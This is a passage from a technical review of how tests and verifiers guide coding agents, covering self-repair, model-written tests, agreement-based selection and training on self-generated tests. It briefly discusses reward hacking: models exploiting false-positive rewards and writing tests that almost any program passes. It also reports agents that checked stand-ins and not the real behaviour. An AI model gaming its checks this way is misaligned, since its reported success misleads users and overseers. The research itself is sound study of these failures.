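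This correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. Cai and colleagues' method, which Gupta and Joshi also review, needs only the false negative rate. It estimates this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second, small verifier.

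Neither method identifies which verdicts are wrong. Attempt B and a correct program both pass, so a correction based on overall error rates gives them the same reward. Cai and colleagues' correction failed on Zhu and Kang's incorrect answers, even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false positives a model could exploit.

A trusted verifier can help even if it is impractical to use at every step. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on one step in ten, the runs that had levelled off recovered most of the lost accuracy. The "python" runs still collapsed unless it ran on every second step.

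Developers can also look for gaps in the tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them on both suites. Tasks with more programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones tended to produce more false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang estimated that repairing the suites for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false rewards. This audit requires a second, stricter suite, which MBPP has but most collections of tasks lack.

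## Revising code with and without test feedback

Tests can also guide an agent as it revises its own program. This self-refinement often improves the program, but some of the improvement comes from having another try.

### What a failing test contributes

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) divides self-repair into four steps: a model drafts a program, the software runs it on the tests, a model explains in words why it failed, and a model writes a revised version. The loop also needs a rule for stopping. Olausson and colleagues treat the explanation as a separate step because error messages are usually too terse to guide a repair. This also lets a different model, or a person, write the explanation.

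Attempt B doesn't check whether numbers are odd, so the explanation might be that it adds even numbers it should skip. The revision adds that check, all three tests pass, and the loop stops.

The failing test helps at every step. It shows that the code has an error, which is easy to miss here because the other two examples pass. Its input and expected output are a counterexample, a concrete case that a correct revision must handle. A record of which lines ran helps locate the error. Once all three tests pass, the agent has a reason to stop.

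The clue to location is often weak. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, uses a standard formula, called Ochiai, to score how suspicious each line ℓ is:

$$s(\ell) = \frac{n_f(\ell)}{\sqrt{N_f\,[n_f(\ell) + n_p(\ell)]}}$$

Here n_f(ℓ) and n_p(ℓ) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run line ℓ, and N_f is the total number of failing tests. A line that runs only in the failing test scores 1. If attempt B has no branches, every line runs in all three tests and scores 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the scores don't distinguish one line from another.

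Jha applied this method to 488 programs written by three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. All of the programs had failed a benchmark's full tests, but the tests visible to an agent could narrow down the fault in only 44 of them (9.0%). The most common obstacle, ahead of tied scores, was that the program passed every visible test. This happened in 212 cases and would have left a loop with no failure to work from.

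### Fixing and breaking

Revision can also damage a program that was already right. Suppose each revision fixes a wrong program with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b. If a share q of programs is right now, the share after one more revision is

$$q' = q + (1-q)f - qb$$

The gains and losses balance when accuracy q equals f/(f + b), and repeated revision moves accuracy towards that value from any starting point. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) use the same equation in *Looping Is Not Reliability* to show that another revision lowers accuracy on average if accuracy is already above f/(f + b).

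Suppose each revision fixes a fraction f = 0.2 of the wrong programs and breaks a fraction b = 0.1 of the correct ones. If 70 out of 100 programs are correct at the start, the first revision fixes 6 of the 30 wrong programs and breaks 7 of the 70 correct ones, which leaves 69 correct. With further revisions, accuracy keeps falling towards 67%, even though a revision is twice as likely to fix a wrong program as to break a correct one.

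A reliable test prevents the losses because the agent stops as soon as its program passes. It never revises a correct program, so b becomes zero. The table compares this with revising without a test and with using a leaky test that accepts one in five wrong programs.

| Revisions | No test | Reliable test | Leaky test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 76.0% | 74.8% |
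| 2 | 68.3% | 80.8% | 77.9% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 90.2% | 81.9% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 96.8% | 83.2% |

Accuracy approaches 100% with the reliable test but levels off at 83.3% with the leaky one, because the agent sometimes stops at an incorrect program. If a test rejects a correct program, the agent revises it and may break it.

Revising code without tests is less likely to raise accuracy when a model's first drafts are usually right. If 95% of drafts are right, revision raises accuracy only if the chance of fixing a wrong draft (f) is more than 19 times the chance of breaking a right one (b).

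In the model, f and b are the same for every program and every round. In practice, a loop fixes the easy cases first and the hard ones remain. Gao and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 30 faulty functions based on HumanEval and had it revise each one three times, repeating this five times for each kind of feedback. With no feedback, 68.7% of the programs were right after the first revision. If the second revision had fixed the same share of the remaining faulty programs and broken none, about 90% would have been right. Instead, the share was still 68.7%, and it reached only 70.7% after the third.

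### Losing a correct program

Gao and colleagues also measured how often revision breaks a working program. When the model received up-to-date results from the visible tests before each revision, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. These percentages imply that the second revision fixed 4 of the 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones, so f was about 0.15 and b about 0.21. In 16% of the runs, the model wrote a correct program and later broke it.

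This drop did not occur when the model learned only whether its program had passed. Accuracy was then 70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0% after the three revisions. Some of the losses with full reports may be artefacts of the setup. In a related experiment that started from correct programs, the same model was scored as breaking five of 135 after receiving an up-to-date report. In all five cases, it replied that the work was done and included no code, which the software counted as a failure.

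An agent that could stop revising would have kept many of these programs. Gao and colleagues replayed several stopping rules on all 900 runs, which covered six kinds of feedback, some of it deliberately outdated or false. When the model alone decided whether it had finished, it accepted a program in 99.8% of runs, and 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring the visible tests to pass reduced that error rate to 2.4%. The share of all runs that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%, and the average number of revisions rose from 1.03 to 1.55.

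False reports of failure can lead a model to break correct code. In the experiment that started from correct programs, Gao and colleagues sometimes supplied a failure report from an earlier, faulty version. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then broke 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. In one task, the correct program shifted letters by 4 places and the faulty version by 12. Given the old report, the 7-billion-parameter model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five trials. A test that wrongly rejects correct code could mislead an agent in the same way.

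### Early enthusiasm and early doubts

Three methods from 2023 made self-refinement popular, each using different feedback. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own output. Reflexion adds a written memory of past failures for later attempts. Self-Debug adds test results and execution traces to the prompt. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, cites all three as evidence that refinement can help. However, he notes that favourable studies often combine the failed code, the test evidence and the instruction to retry, which makes it hard to tell which part helped.

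In the best-known objection, also from 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. A review by Kamoi and colleagues reached the compatible conclusion that self-correction "works well in tasks that can use reliable external feedback" (quoted in *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam, 2026).

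Work by Tyen and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues summarise, suggests one reason test feedback helps. Models often failed to find an error that they could correct once shown where it was. A failing test doesn't always identify the faulty line, but it at least shows that there is an error to find.

### Repairing a draft or starting again

Revising a program takes model calls that could instead be used to write new programs. Olausson and colleagues compared these two uses of the same budget on HumanEval and on 300 APPS problems. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for an APPS problem and repaired each failure once, for up to 20 programs in total, its success rate was 1.05 times the rate from writing 20 new programs. When it wrote two programs and tried up to ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times the rate from writing 22 new programs. Repair worked best when most of the budget went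 to varied first drafts, because at least one was then more likely to be close to correct.

The benefit of repair also varied with the model and the problems. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of first drafts, but it gained up to 34% on the hardest group of problems.

Better explanations of errors made repair more useful. In a small study, Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations with ones written by human programmers, and the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. When a stronger model explained a weaker model's errors, repair beat fresh attempts at every budget. GPT-4 could often fix an error when given a good explanation, but was worse at producing the explanation itself.

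Both sides of this comparison used the full test suite, which was needed to find a working program among the 20 fresh ones. The near tie shows that GPT-4 gained little from the test's message beyond learning whether the program passed, but GPT-4 might still have done worse without tests.

### Separating the message from the extra attempt

In more recent experiments, Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small Qwen coding models up to eight retries on each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, an expanded version of the MBPP exercises. In one version, the model only received the task again. In the others, it also saw its failed program with either a placebo (an uninformative notice of failure), the actual test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the error before rewriting. The table shows the share of tasks solved, including those solved on the first attempt.

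| Model size | First attempt only | Fresh attempts | Failure notice | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Whether retrying with test output appears to help depends on the comparison. For the smallest model, it scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. The test output did not help significantly more than the uninformative notice at any model size.

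Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started again. Showing the failed program with an uninformative notice hurt better models less. Across six configurations from two model families, it lowered performance by 13.8 points for the model with the weakest first attempts and by 1.9 points for the one with the strongest. An error in a nearly correct program is presumably easier to fix by editing.

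İşcan tested harder cases, using models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each of the 290 cases paired a model with a task on which eight earlier programs had all failed. The model then had four more tries under each of five conditions.

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and the failing examples | 26 |
| The failing examples only | 15 |
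| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The content of the feedback mattered in these results: real failing examples led to 26 solutions, while generic advice in the same format led to 11, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But starting again did equally well, so the examples only made up for the harm of showing the failed program. The finding also conflicts with Verma's, and in a separate sample of 60 cases, generic advice did better than real examples. It is therefore unclear whether small models benefit from a test's details.

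Jha found a similar pattern in larger models by letting them rewrite only the most suspicious lines. For 177 failed programs, an expanded test suite gave enough information to choose those lines. Targeted edits produced a correct program in 4.4% of tries, while fresh attempts succeeded in 10.1%. In almost half of the targeted edits, the model wrote back the exact lines the software had removed. Each targeted edit used about 22 generated tokens, compared with 371 for a whole program, but 16 edits still solved fewer cases (6.8%) than one fresh attempt.

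The models in these experiments weren't trained to use feedback. Gehring and colleagues trained models to do this in the RLEF experiment and got a large gain, so results from models without that training may understate how much feedback can help.

### Better feedback and diminishing returns

A more capable critic can also make feedback more useful. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) paired 13 open models, ranging from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, as students and teachers. The student had up to ten attempts at each problem, and the teacher commented after each wrong answer. In the basic setup, the teacher had not seen the solution.

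On Codeforces programming problems, student models that retried with only their earlier attempts to look at reached 52.8% on average, 17.8 points above their first attempts. Students that wrote their own feedback reached 57.0%, and those with the best available teacher reached 68.7%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. The choice of student affected the gains more than the choice of teacher, which suggests that good feedback does little for a model that can't act on it.

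Even for the students that only retried, an oracle verifier checked each answer and ended the episode when the answer was right, so they could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Their gains therefore don't show that a model can improve its work without outside feedback.

Most of the improvement came early. Across four sets of problems, the second attempt accounted for 31% to 58% of the total gain from ten attempts, and the first five attempts accounted for 71% to 87%. In Verma's experiment, about half of the gain came in the first two retries. Gains would shrink even if every revision were equally effective, because fewer wrong programs remain each time. In the reliable-test column above, the first revision adds 6 points and the tenth adds 0.8. In practice, gains can shrink faster because the remaining problems are harder.

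Improving results through more attempts can also take much more computation. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 ways to use extra computation on reasoning tasks, including self-refinement. The largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times the computation.

### Correction without tests in newer models

Huang and colleagues' negative result predates today's reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models sometimes find and correct their own mistakes before submitting a first attempt.

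Some models can also repair simple finished programs without feedback. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with fixed starting programs, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repaired 126 of 135 wrong programs without a test report and 120 with an up-to-date one. But it also broke 10 of 135 correct programs without a report, compared with 4 when it had one. Putting these rates into the formula gives a long-run accuracy of about 93% without reports and 97% with them. Accuracy was higher with reports because the model broke fewer correct programs, even though it repaired slightly fewer wrong ones. The programs were short HumanEval functions that the model may have seen in training, and the experiment included only tasks for which earlier runs had produced a correct program.

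Kadam's results for newer models are less encouraging. Kadam ran ten techniques for improving code, including self-refinement, on one leading closed model and three open ones. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. On HumanEval+, an expanded version of HumanEval, almost every technique lowered the scores of the two strongest models. That fits the fix-and-break model, in which there is more correct code to break when first drafts are accurate. However, the techniques were meant to make code more readable, faster or more secure, so this is only indirect evidence about finding bugs.

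The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a more specific 2026 finding that unaided correction has some value when a model can recheck its answer against explicit constraints. A coding task with precise requirements might meet that condition better than one with a vague description. The survey also reports that almost every new refinement system uses an outside signal, such as a test or a retrieved document. This shows which methods researchers find promising, but it doesn't prove that unaided correction fails.

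Leading agents can do surprisingly well on whole repositories without running the code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 SWE-bench tasks under different conditions. Agents could either run tests freely or were told not to run them and worked without the project's dependencies. For two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, the success rate was an average of 1.25 points lower without tests, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens without tests.

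This doesn't show that the agents found and corrected their own mistakes. In 54% to 66% of cases they made only one edit, so much of their success came from getting the patch right the first time. Of the patches that failed when agents were free to run tests, 81% to 100% had passed the agents' own checks. Better feedback might have helped in those cases, but the tests the agents ran didn't expose the fault.

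The agents may also have recognised some of the fixes, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with an older open model whose training data ended before the benchmark's release. The model solved 10% of the tasks with or without tests. But the issues and their fixes were already public in 2023, and such a low success rate makes any effect of the tests hard to detect.

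### When the agent learns what failed

Even current models may fail to fix a problem that has been accurately reported to them. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of these models on 61 projects in which a simulated user adds requirements in stages. In one project, a drawing program, the user asks for connecting lines that reroute when a shape moves. If a line stays where it was, the user reports that, and the agent gets up to two chances to correct its work at each stage.

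Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within those two revisions. If both revisions were equally effective, f would be about 0.08. The rate is low partly because the agents had already failed these stages once, and because a stage counted as correct only when everything requested so far worked. Later changes also broke 11.4% of the requirements that had been working. This rate can't go into the same formula as the first, because it is a share of individual requirements rather than whole stages.

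Even so, the average share of projects completed rose from 51.6% when the user only added requirements to 64.1% when the user also reported failures, while token use rose by 47.2%. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest success rate without failure reports, improved from 68.9% to 72.1%, and Grok 4.6 improved from 37.7% to 63.9%.

Feng and colleagues also examined how the agents had checked their work in failed runs. In 75.3% of these runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would experience or tested a helper function or a stand-in. In one case, an internal routine for merging data passed the agent's own test, but the live service behaved as before.

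## Using tests the model wrote itself

An agent without tests can write its own. Pipelines that generate tests for training usually take the expected outputs from an accepted solution. An agent working on a task has no such solution, so the same model writes both the program and the expected outputs, often from the same reading of the task.

### The same mistake in code and tests

Suppose a model is given the earlier task of adding up the odd elements in even positions, but without the three examples, and it counts positions from one instead of zero. Its program then adds the odd elements in the second position, the fourth and so on. When the model writes tests, it uses the same rule to work out the expected values.

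| Input | Correct answer | Model's program | Expected value in the model's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| [30, 13, 24, 321] | 0 | 334 | 334 |

All three tests pass even though all three answers are wrong, and ten more tests based on the same reading would pass too. Running the tests can't catch a mistake that is in both the code and the expected values. It can still catch a slip in the code, such as a loop that stops one element early, because the model probably didn't repeat that slip when it worked out the expected values.

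A model's test can be wrong when its program is correct. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from HumanEval in which the function has to return the last position in a list where an element is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, but one of its own tests had an expected value of 1 where the right answer was 4. (In a steadily decreasing list, such as [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], the last such position is 4 and the first is 1.) After seeing the failure, GPT-4o abandoned its correct reading of the problem and rewrote the program incorrectly.

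### A limit on trying again

Instead of repairing a failed program, an agent can keep writing fresh ones until one passes. Let p be the chance that a fresh program is right, and let TPR and FPR be the rates at which right and wrong programs pass the tests. A fresh program is right and passes with probability p·TPR, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The agent throws failures away, and the next program has the same chances as the last. The share of accepted programs that are right is therefore

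$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

In this formula, the share doesn't depend on how many programs the agent writes. With p = 0.2, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, it is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right program | Accepts a wrong program | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 8.0% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 23.9% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
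| 20 | 69.1% | 30.7% | 0.2% |
| No limit | 69.2% | 30.8% | 0% |

Better tests or a better model would raise the ceiling. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05 would raise it to 82%, while eliminating false negatives would raise it only to 71%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) established and measured this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, then checked them with the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

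They also considered the harm from accepting wrong programs. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting programs does more good than harm only when more than 80% of them are right. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even ignoring the compute used for the attempts. More attempts made the result worse because the models solved the easy tasks early, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where p is small and most programs that pass are wrong.

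Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, assumed that these never reject a correct program, and left model-written tests as an open question. Model-written tests can be worse than the formula suggests, because TPR and FPR differ between tasks. If the model has misread a task, its tests reject correct programs and accept programs based on the same misreading. The ceiling on that task is then zero, and extra attempts only make the agent more likely to accept a wrong program.

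### Debugging with self-written tests

*Reflexion* (2023) reported one of the first measurements of model-written tests. Its coding agent wrote up to six tests for each problem. Of the Python programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. However, Chen, Tao and colleagues point out that *Reflexion* also checked programs against the benchmark's hidden tests before repairing them, so its gains don't show what an agent can achieve with its own tests alone.

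Chen, Tao and colleagues removed that help. They had four models write ten tests per problem and repair any program that failed them, for up to two rounds. The table shows the share of HumanEval+ problems solved after the second round. In the last column, the model received the values of its program's variables during runs on the test inputs it had written, but not the expected outputs or whether the program had passed.

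| Model | First attempt | With the benchmark's tests | With its own tests | With variable values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

All four models improved with the benchmark's tests and got worse with their own. The models could evidently use failure reports, so the problem was mostly in the reports that their own tests produced. About 90% of the expected outputs that GPT-4o wrote for HumanEval were right, but only 59% of its ten-test suites had no errors. If the errors had been spread at random, only about 34% of the suites would have had none. The errors were therefore concentrated on particular problems, perhaps because GPT-4o had misread them or because their answers are hard to work out by hand.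 Larger suites were more likely to contain an error, and with 20 tests per problem, the share without errors fell to 48%.

Self-written tests do more harm on easy problems. GPT-4o's first program passed the original HumanEval tests on 92% of problems, so a failure report could be correct for at most 8% of its programs. On both HumanEval and MBPP, the models' tests failed more correct programs than wrong ones, and revising a correct program might break it. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, first attempts were wrong more often, so a failure report was more likely to be correct. GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it received only pass-or-fail results. The other three models gained nothing overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it received the details of each failure.

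These models date from 2024, and newer ones write better tests. A safer way to use execution may be to show the model what a program does on a chosen input, which can't mislead it the way a wrong expected output can. This slightly improved the results of three of the four models, as the last column of the table shows.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) tries to protect correct programs by letting the model revise either the code or the tests after a failure. This could have preserved GPT-4o's correct program in the HumanEval case. But the model can also change a correct test to fit a wrong program, since nothing outside the model determines which is at fault.

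### Choosing programs by agreement

*CodeT* (2022) relies on many programs and many tests rather than any single program or test. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes its steps. A model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then ranks the groups by how many tests they pass and how many programs they contain. The final answer comes from the top group.

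Suppose a model writes six programs for the small task. Some are correct and the rest are attempt B, which ignores oddness. The model also writes five tests, one of which is wrong.

| Test | Correct program | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12 | Passes | Passes |
| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] gives 9 | Passes | Passes |
| [2, 1] gives 0 | Passes | Fails |
| [7, 0, 4] gives 7 | Passes | Fails |
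| [30, 13, 24, 321] gives 54 (wrong) | Fails | Passes |

A simple score multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass. With four correct programs and two copies of attempt B, the correct group scores 4 × 4 = 16 and the other scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the correct group wins despite the wrong test. If only two programs are correct and four are attempt B, the wrong group wins by 12 to 8, even though four of the five tests are right. Agreement therefore helps when wrong programs are wrong in different ways, but fails when most of them share one misreading.

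Other methods use agreement to improve the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts *CodeT*'s check to discard doubtful tests. *DuET* (2026) takes a vote on each expected output. Some votes come from running generated programs, and others from a model working through pseudocode. Using pseudocode avoids coding slips, but both kinds of vote depend on the model's understanding of the problem.

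Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, go further and improve the programs and the tests together, without any trusted tests or training. The model first lists possible approaches to a problem and ways each might fail, which suggest inputs for tests. It predicts the output for each input four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three predictions match. The system then runs 16 programs on 16 tests and makes four kinds of change, for up to five rounds:

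- It replaces programs that fail every test.
- It rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass, in case that test and those programs share a mistake.
- It finds the test that the most programs pass, leaving aside tests that all pass, and has the model repair the programs that fail it.
- It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails, since they can't separate good programs from bad ones.

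If several programs tie at the end, the system runs them on new inputs and picks one from the group whose outputs agree most.

On four sets of difficult problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 22.1% when it wrote 16 programs and chose one using its own tests. *CodeT*'s ranking raised this only to 22.9%, and the full *CoSPlay* procedure raised it to 33.2%. The share of tests with correct expected outputs rose from 14.6% to 78.3%.

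That increase in test accuracy was less useful than it looks. On the Codeforces problems, 85.0% of the final tests were correct, yet the system chose a correct program for only 16.8% of problems. One reason is that only 6.8% of the programs it chose from were correct. Another may be that the model's predictions agree most often on easy inputs, which wrong programs also handle correctly. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement filter can discard useful difficult inputs, and they add random inputs for breadth.

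The procedure can also fail when a model is too weak for the problems, because the tests it writes are so often wrong that passing more of them no longer makes a program more likely to be right. Strong models have less to gain. The average score of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, rose from 65.7% to 68.2%. Its Codeforces score rose from 39.3% to 50.0%, while its average on the other three sets barely changed.

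### Tests for repository fixes

An agent fixing a repository can write its own fail-to-pass tests. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether such tests also tell good fixes from bad ones in general. They gathered 82,579 agent-written patches for 619 tasks. According to the official tests, each task had an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. Twelve agents then wrote a test suite for each task, and the researchers ran each suite on all of that task's patches.

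| Agent's model | Suite reproduces the issue | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Suite gets everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is the share of tasks on which an agent's suite reproduced the issue, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. The best result was 9.21%, or 57 of the 619 tasks. The differences between the top three agents could be due to chance.

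This standard is very strict, since one misjudged patch among more than a hundred fails a task. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks whose issues most agents could easily reproduce. The average rates better indicate how useful the tests would be in practice, but they are still poor. GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. If one fresh patch in five is correct, those rates limit the success rate of resampling to roughly 52%, lower than in the invented example above. Rajan found that most model-written repair tests fail on the reference fix, which suggests that those tests also tend to be too strict.

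Some of the disagreements are not clearly the agent's fault. In one task, the web server Caddy fails to start when a setting lists several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's suite didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty list, so the official tests also check something that a reader of the issue couldn't know.

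### Whether agents benefit from writing tests

If agents' tests are this unreliable, writing them may do little to improve the final patch. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran six models in a simple command-line agent that let the models choose whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and created test files on 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% and created them on 83.6%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them on 97.6%.

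Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them, telling two to write new test files and two not to.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
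| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant, but the tests may still have helped. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer tasks, and the results are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Each model attempted each task once under each instruction, so these swaps may be ordinary variation between runs.

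The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out code on the command line, so the experiment measures only the value of new test files. Lin and colleagues found that two leading agents did almost as well without running tests, which suggests that those other checks also helped little on this kind of task.

Faulty expected outputs may do less damage here than in the HumanEval experiments, partly because the agents mainly used their test files to see what the code did, much like the models that saw only variable values. All five models that wrote enough files to analyse used more print statements than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 print statements and five assertions per task it solved with test files.

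### Training on tests the model wrote

If a model is rewarded in training whenever its code passes its own tests, it earns a reward even when the code and tests share a mistake. It could also raise its reward by writing tests that almost any program passes. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu lists such self-confirming loops among the typical failures of systems that train themselves. It also found that demonstrated gains depend on the strength of the check, which ranges from a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest, to proof checkers, the strongest. The methods that train on self-made tasks therefore keep some check outside the model.

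In *Absolute Zero* (2025), that check is software that runs code. The model proposes a short program and an input, and the software runs them to confirm that the program works, is safe and always gives the same output. The model then practises on tasks made from these runs, such as predicting the output, finding an input that leads to a given output, or reconstructing a program from examples of what it does. The oracle problem disappears because the program defines the right answer. Attempt B would be a valid task here because it does return 54 for [30, 13, 24, 321], so this training can't teach a model that attempt B is the wrong answer to somebody's request.

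Hu and colleagues included models trained this way in their comparison. Self-play without trusted tests improved these models considerably, but not more than conventional training did. The 7-billion-parameter model chose a correct program from 16 on 21.9% of problems, up from 12.0% before self-play, while Qwen's ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model reached 24.5%. At 14 billion parameters, the scores were 30.3% after self-play and 32.8% for the instruction-trained version.

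Self-play SWE-RL, also from 2025, applies the idea to repositories. One model alternately plants bugs in a working project and repairs them. Tests, rather than a written issue, define each bug. The original project serves as the outside check because it supplies working code to return to.

Training a model to write both programs and tests can work better if some trusted tests are available. CURE, another model in Hu and colleagues' comparison, learned from about 4,500 problems with trusted tests. Those tests identify which of the model's programs are correct, and the programs are then used to check the tests it wrote. At 7 billion parameters, this training raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 54.9% and the share of problems solved from 22.1% to 32.9%. *CoSPlay* solved about the same share of problems from the same starting model without training, but it has to repeat its extra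 work on every new problem. Combining the two methods raised the share solved to 38.6%.

Learning to write better tests may also make a model better at repairs. Lu and colleagues trained one version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate another model's successful repairs, and a second version to imitate that model's test writing as well. They chose the test-writing examples by how well the finished tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The second version judged every patch correctly on 3.9% of the *SWEPatchTest* tasks, up from 1.3%. Its repair success rate also rose from 67.5% to 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 46.6% to 50.7% on SWE-bench Pro.

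The second version trained on about three times as much data, which may explain some of the improvement. When the researchers kept the amount of test-writing data equal and changed only how they chose it, their selection method raised repair scores by just 0.2 to 1.0 points over choosing tests that reproduced the issue. The method also needs patches already labelled right or wrong, which are hardest to collect for projects without tests.

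## Rewards for work that tests cannot check

Coding agents also build web pages, fill in spreadsheets, write reports and carry out projects that would take a person days. Most of this work has no test suite, and writing one is hard.

A task may have many acceptable results. Two web pages can both meet a request without sharing a layout or a line of code, and a page that loads without errors can still look bad or contain a button that does nothing. An automated check can miss a failure, as when a site displays "order placed" but its database holds no order. Some actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, are hard to undo. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, so a developer has to build a copy of the mailbox or website that software can reset. A poor design for a large program may cause trouble only after months of maintenance, too late for the weight update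 that should have penalised it.

### An office task and its check

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a small office task in which an agent must state a company's revenue for the 2025 financial year, using the final financial report. The draft report gives €100 million and the final report gives €120 million. Two attempts use the draft, a third uses the final report, and all three wrongly give the currency as US dollars.

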